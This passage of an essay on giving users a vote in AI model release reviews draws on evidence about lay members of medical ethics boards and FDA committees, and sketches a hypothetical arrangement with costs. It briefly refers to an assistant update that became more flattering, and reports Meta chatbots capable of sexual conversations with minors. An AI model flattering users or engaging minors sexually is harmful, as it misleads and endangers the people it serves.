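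Two current or former employees told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded the company's AI product managers in 2024 for introducing digital companions too cautiously. They said he was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. If the two employees are right, the product managers were more cautious than Zuckerberg, even though staff who are paid to launch products might be expected to push for speed.

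Later court documents concern who could use the chatbots, which is closer to a release decision. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over sexual material that reached children on its platforms. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that internal documents from the case indicate Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the feature off.

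Meta said that the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. An attorney general chooses documents that help the state's case, and other documents may show Zuckerberg's reasons more favorably. But on the evidence published so far, Meta already had employees who saw the danger to children and proposed a remedy. Adding another person with the same concern would have helped only if that person could delay the product until parents could switch it off.

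## What lay members have changed in medical review

Medicine's experience with lay members is the best available evidence of what users might change at an AI company. Lay members help a review board see how a study looks to the people who might join it, but researchers have not shown that they change which studies or drugs go ahead.

### Who sits and who votes

In the United States, a research ethics board, officially called an institutional review board, must approve most federally funded studies on people before they begin. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to include at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one with no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. A parallel FDA rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, forbids boards made up entirely of one profession.

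An office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has ruled that one person can fill both the nonscientific and the unaffiliated seat, so a board of 15 could have a single outsider. Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, thinks the government should reconsider this ruling. But the outsider does have a vote, and under section 46.108 of the same code, a board can normally approve a study only at a meeting that a nonscientist attends. The board also makes the decision itself, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations.

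The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, uses advisory committees made up mostly of scientists and doctors. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) explains that the FDA's drug committees must by law include a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for people with the condition under discussion and their carers.

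Not all of these members vote. The FDA (2024) called for nominations of both voting and nonvoting consumer representatives, and let consumer organisations help choose them. Kanter and Mankowitz treat the consumer and patient representatives on drug committees as voting members. Under rules reproduced by FindLaw, nonvoting members, such as the industry representative, can vote only on procedural matters such as the minutes and future meeting dates, but they must still represent their side in all deliberations.

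The committee's vote is advisory. The FDA makes the final decision, and it usually agrees with the committee. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the agency's action matched the committee's recommendation after 75 of 88 meetings.

### What lay members talk about

Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 ethics board meetings at large medical centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*. Community members, as boards often call their outside members, made up 29 of the 249 people at the meetings. Lidz and colleagues also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

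Boards usually ask one or more members to read an application closely and introduce it to the rest. Community members were hesitant to take the lead in this and rarely did. They contributed less than other second or third reviewers, but paid more attention to confidentiality. They were much more active when they had no assigned role, and then focused on what the consent form told participants.

Lay members can spot language in consent forms that patients won't understand. A cardiologist may see nothing wrong with a form that mentions "serial venipuncture", while a schoolteacher asks whether that means a needle every day. One board chair told Klitzman that doctors couldn't read a form the way someone with a sixth-grade education would, so they asked their lay members. That board postponed a study if its consent form wasn't clear.

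Lay members stay quiet partly for reasons that have little to do with being lay. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied board meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that chairs and lead reviewers contributed substantially, while other members added little. They concluded that smaller boards might do the job equally well.

Consent is also the subject a board is least likely to forget. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* reports that 98% of the recorded reviews covered it, while far fewer covered fair selection of participants. Lay members may therefore have improved a discussion the board would have had anyway. They might have added more by asking about selection, for example why a risky study was recruiting only at a free clinic.

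Lay members pay the least attention to scientific design. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that most concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest. It also describes a study that compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards. The nonscientists thought they lacked expertise, while the community advisers considered themselves experts on their own community. A company may therefore get more from someone by inviting her as "a user of screen readers" than as "a non-specialist".

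### Whether votes and outcomes differ

The 38 studies in Tumilty and colleagues' review are 19 surveys, 13 interview studies, five case studies and one exercise in deliberative writing. None is an experiment that gave similar boards different numbers of lay members and compared their decisions. Tumilty and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on which mix of members works best.

In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (2022), Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues analysed the transcripts of 49 meetings between 2011 and mid-2016. Voting members spoke an average of roughly 1,250 words per meeting. Those who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians spoke about 213 fewer words than doctors did, but their odds of voting against approval were about 2.4 times as high as the doctors'.

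These members were engineers, pharmacists, bioethicists and other experts, so the result isn't direct evidence about lay people. It does show that quiet members may still disagree, and that votes can vary with profession. But 43 of the 49 panels favoured approval.

Patients who spoke during the public part of these meetings got little response. Panel members asked them questions at only two of the 49 meetings.

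There is even less evidence from drug committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not examine how nonexpert voters affected the recommendations. It found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval, so it might still approve a drug that a lay member had helped to vote down. The study of temporary members found no clear difference between how often the majority of temporary members (87.5%) and the majority of permanent members (80.7%) matched the FDA's action (P = 0.22). That comparison wasn't specific to lay members either.

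### Representatives with ties to industry

Patient and consumer representatives can bring in the commercial interests they are supposed to balance. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings of FDA drug committees from 2013 to 2022. They looked for representatives who were actively involved in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies in the same year.

At least one representative had such a tie at 38% of the meetings. At about 25 meetings (10.7%), the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The committee on nervous system drugs had the highest share for consumer representatives, at 88.9% of its meetings. Representatives often didn't disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The true figures are probably higher because many groups publish little about their donors.

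Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the money changed anyone's vote. A group for people with a rare disease might accept a grant from the only firm developing a treatment and still judge the drug honestly. But at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so one representative could sometimes affect the result. The three earlier studies of patients' representatives cited in *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* are little help, because they all concerned people who spoke at FDA meetings as members of the public.

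An AI company would face this problem quickly, since it could easily fund the charities that supply its user representatives.

### How lay members describe their influence

Klitzman summarises a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 nonscientific and unaffiliated members of 11 ethics boards. Of these members, 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* reports that 94% still called the experience positive overall. The respondents had served for 8.4 years on average, and almost three-quarters had advanced degrees. The sample would not include members who had felt useless and left after a year.

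The nonscientists on the NIH's own boards were more content. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed 28 of them, and 89% replied. Nearly three-quarters thought reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. They felt others on the board listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. They may have been more content because the NIH treated them better, or because their job was clear and limited.

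Klitzman's 46 interviews, mostly with chairs and administrators, suggest that many boards hadn't decided what the community members' job was. One board's community members included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. Another board trusted an American Indian representative who turned out to know little about the culture. Some clergy promoted studies at their churches and helped recruit participants, which made them useful to the researchers but less independent. Training was often minimal, and one person recalled being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing".

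### Conditions that seem to help

Nobody appears to have tested which conditions make lay members effective, but the complaints and practices in these studies point to several.

A review board should have more than one lay member. Two American advisory bodies wanted public members to make up at least a quarter of a board, according to the National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight*. In Britain's National Health Service, about a third of a research ethics committee's members are lay, according to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*. World Health Organization guidance, cited in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, calls for enough lay members to influence decisions. Germany's drug-funding committee has standing patient members and also appoints patients for a single topic, as *HTA decision-making for drugs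 for rare diseases* explains. An AI company could likewise appoint users for a single decision, for example blind users when an update affects them.

Training and practice probably matter too. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* found that the patient member of a clinic's advisory board on helping people stop smoking spoke for 6% of the meeting time, while administrators spoke for 19%. By the last meeting, the patient was speaking for about twice as long as average. This is only weak evidence, because the board designed a service and did not review anything.

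Lay members also need to see the whole application, because a member who sees only the consent form can't comment on anything else. Some of the boards in Klitzman's study gave lay members full applications to review, and others limited them to the form.

Having a vote may affect whether people attend. One nonvoting member of a German committee that advises on which medicines people can buy without a prescription felt "not a real member", and some others reportedly missed most meetings. *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany* also reports that the nonvoting health practitioners had economic interests in the outcome, which made some participants wary of giving them a vote. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design*, a practical guide for bodies that decide which treatments to fund, recommends a vote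 for every formal member.

Finally, someone should have to respond when lay members object. The board that postponed a study over an unclear consent form had such a rule, at least informally. The federal regulations also require an ethics board's minutes to summarise disputed issues and their resolution.

### One possible arrangement for a model release

Suppose the company whose chat assistant guesses instead of asking questions adopts these conditions for its launch review. It leaves its review of severe harm to specialists. Six employees and two users can vote, so users hold a quarter of the votes. The assistant's product manager attends without a vote.

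Consumer and disability organisations choose the user members for a fixed two-year term, and the company can't remove them for opposing a launch. They receive a set fee and disclose any money their organisations get from AI companies. Before their first meeting, they train for two days, learning what an A/B test can miss and practising on the file of an old release.

For each launch, the users try the new version and read the same file as the employees, including complaints and testers' doubts. The product manager presents the update, answers questions and leaves before the final discussion. The FDA's industry representative also takes part without a vote, but represents manufacturers in general rather than one product.

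Any voting member can write an objection of up to a page. The executive who makes the release decision must answer it in writing before launch and either change something or explain why the objection doesn't justify a change. The company publishes both in its release notes, with trade secrets removed.

In this case, one user member has claimed disability benefits. She notices that the A/B test lasted one week, but the benefits office takes six weeks to reject a claim. The product manager confirms that people filling in official forms relied on the old version's questions. The employees still vote to ship, outvoting the users six to two. The executive now has to answer the objection, and may well decide that keeping the questions for official forms is easier than publicly defending their removal.

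A similar rule might have helped with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because someone would have had to sign an explanation of why the A/B test results outweighed the testers' doubts.

### What it would cost

Relias Media's *Finding the best role for community members* describes one ethics board that gives members a week and a half's notice of briefings. This is the only lead time given in the medical sources. The other figures below are rough guesses.

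| Step | Extra work per release | Delay to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write a plain-language guide to the file | 2 days | None if they start early |
| Two users read the file and try the update | 4 days (2 each) | Up to 10 days |
| Review meeting | 1 day (half a day for each user) | 1 day |
| Staff answer objections | 2 days | 3 days |
| Follow-up meeting two months after launch | 1 day (half a day for each user) | None |
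| Total | 10 days | 4 to 14 days |

The lower figure for the delay assumes that the users read the file while the company finishes its own tests. Ten days of work is very little for a large company, but the frequency of releases is a bigger problem. OpenAI published three system cards in October 2026 alone. At 36 releases a year, each user member would have to give up 108 days, which few people with jobs could manage.

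A pool of eight members who took turns in pairs would reduce that to 27 days each, plus training. But each member would gain experience more slowly, and members of the FDA's device panels who had attended more meetings were more likely to vote against approval. It may be better to keep two members and call them only for changes to personality, memory or the treatment of children.

The confidentiality risk looks manageable. The FDA lets a nonvoting industry member see trade secrets only after appointing that person as a special government employee, which brings legal duties. A company could bind user members by contract and have them read the file on company devices, as it might with outside evaluators. User members don't need the model's weights, training methods or any test results about weapons. A leak could still reveal a feature or a launch date to a competitor.

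Secrecy would also make the user members less representative. If the former claimant can't mention the update to anyone, she can't ask other claimants whether they would miss the questions. She should at least be free to say afterwards that she objected.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The best-documented contribution of lay members is reading consent forms as trial participants would, and this has only a weak equivalent at an AI company. People who join a medical trial sign a form that explains its risks, while ChatGPT users mostly start typing without one. A user member could check whether people understand a notice about what a companion app stores about them, but users get no notice that an assistant has become more flattering.

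A hospital that wants to run federally funded trials must keep at least one nonscientist on its review board. No regulator requires AI companies to give users a seat in release decisions, so a company could abolish its user seats after an awkward vote, much as it can end a public-input exercise. The FDA is also separate from the firms whose drugs it judges, while the executive who answers a user's objection works for the company that wants to launch the model.

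FDA panels leave a public record, so Maisel-Campbell and colleagues could count every word. An AI company's meetings would probably stay private, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its user members had any influence. Publishing objections and answers would help a little.

A more basic difficulty is that two user members who try an update for a few days will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. The follow-up meeting gives them another chance to catch it, if the company has counted serious cases by then. But the company may have replaced its assistant twice before they meet, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.
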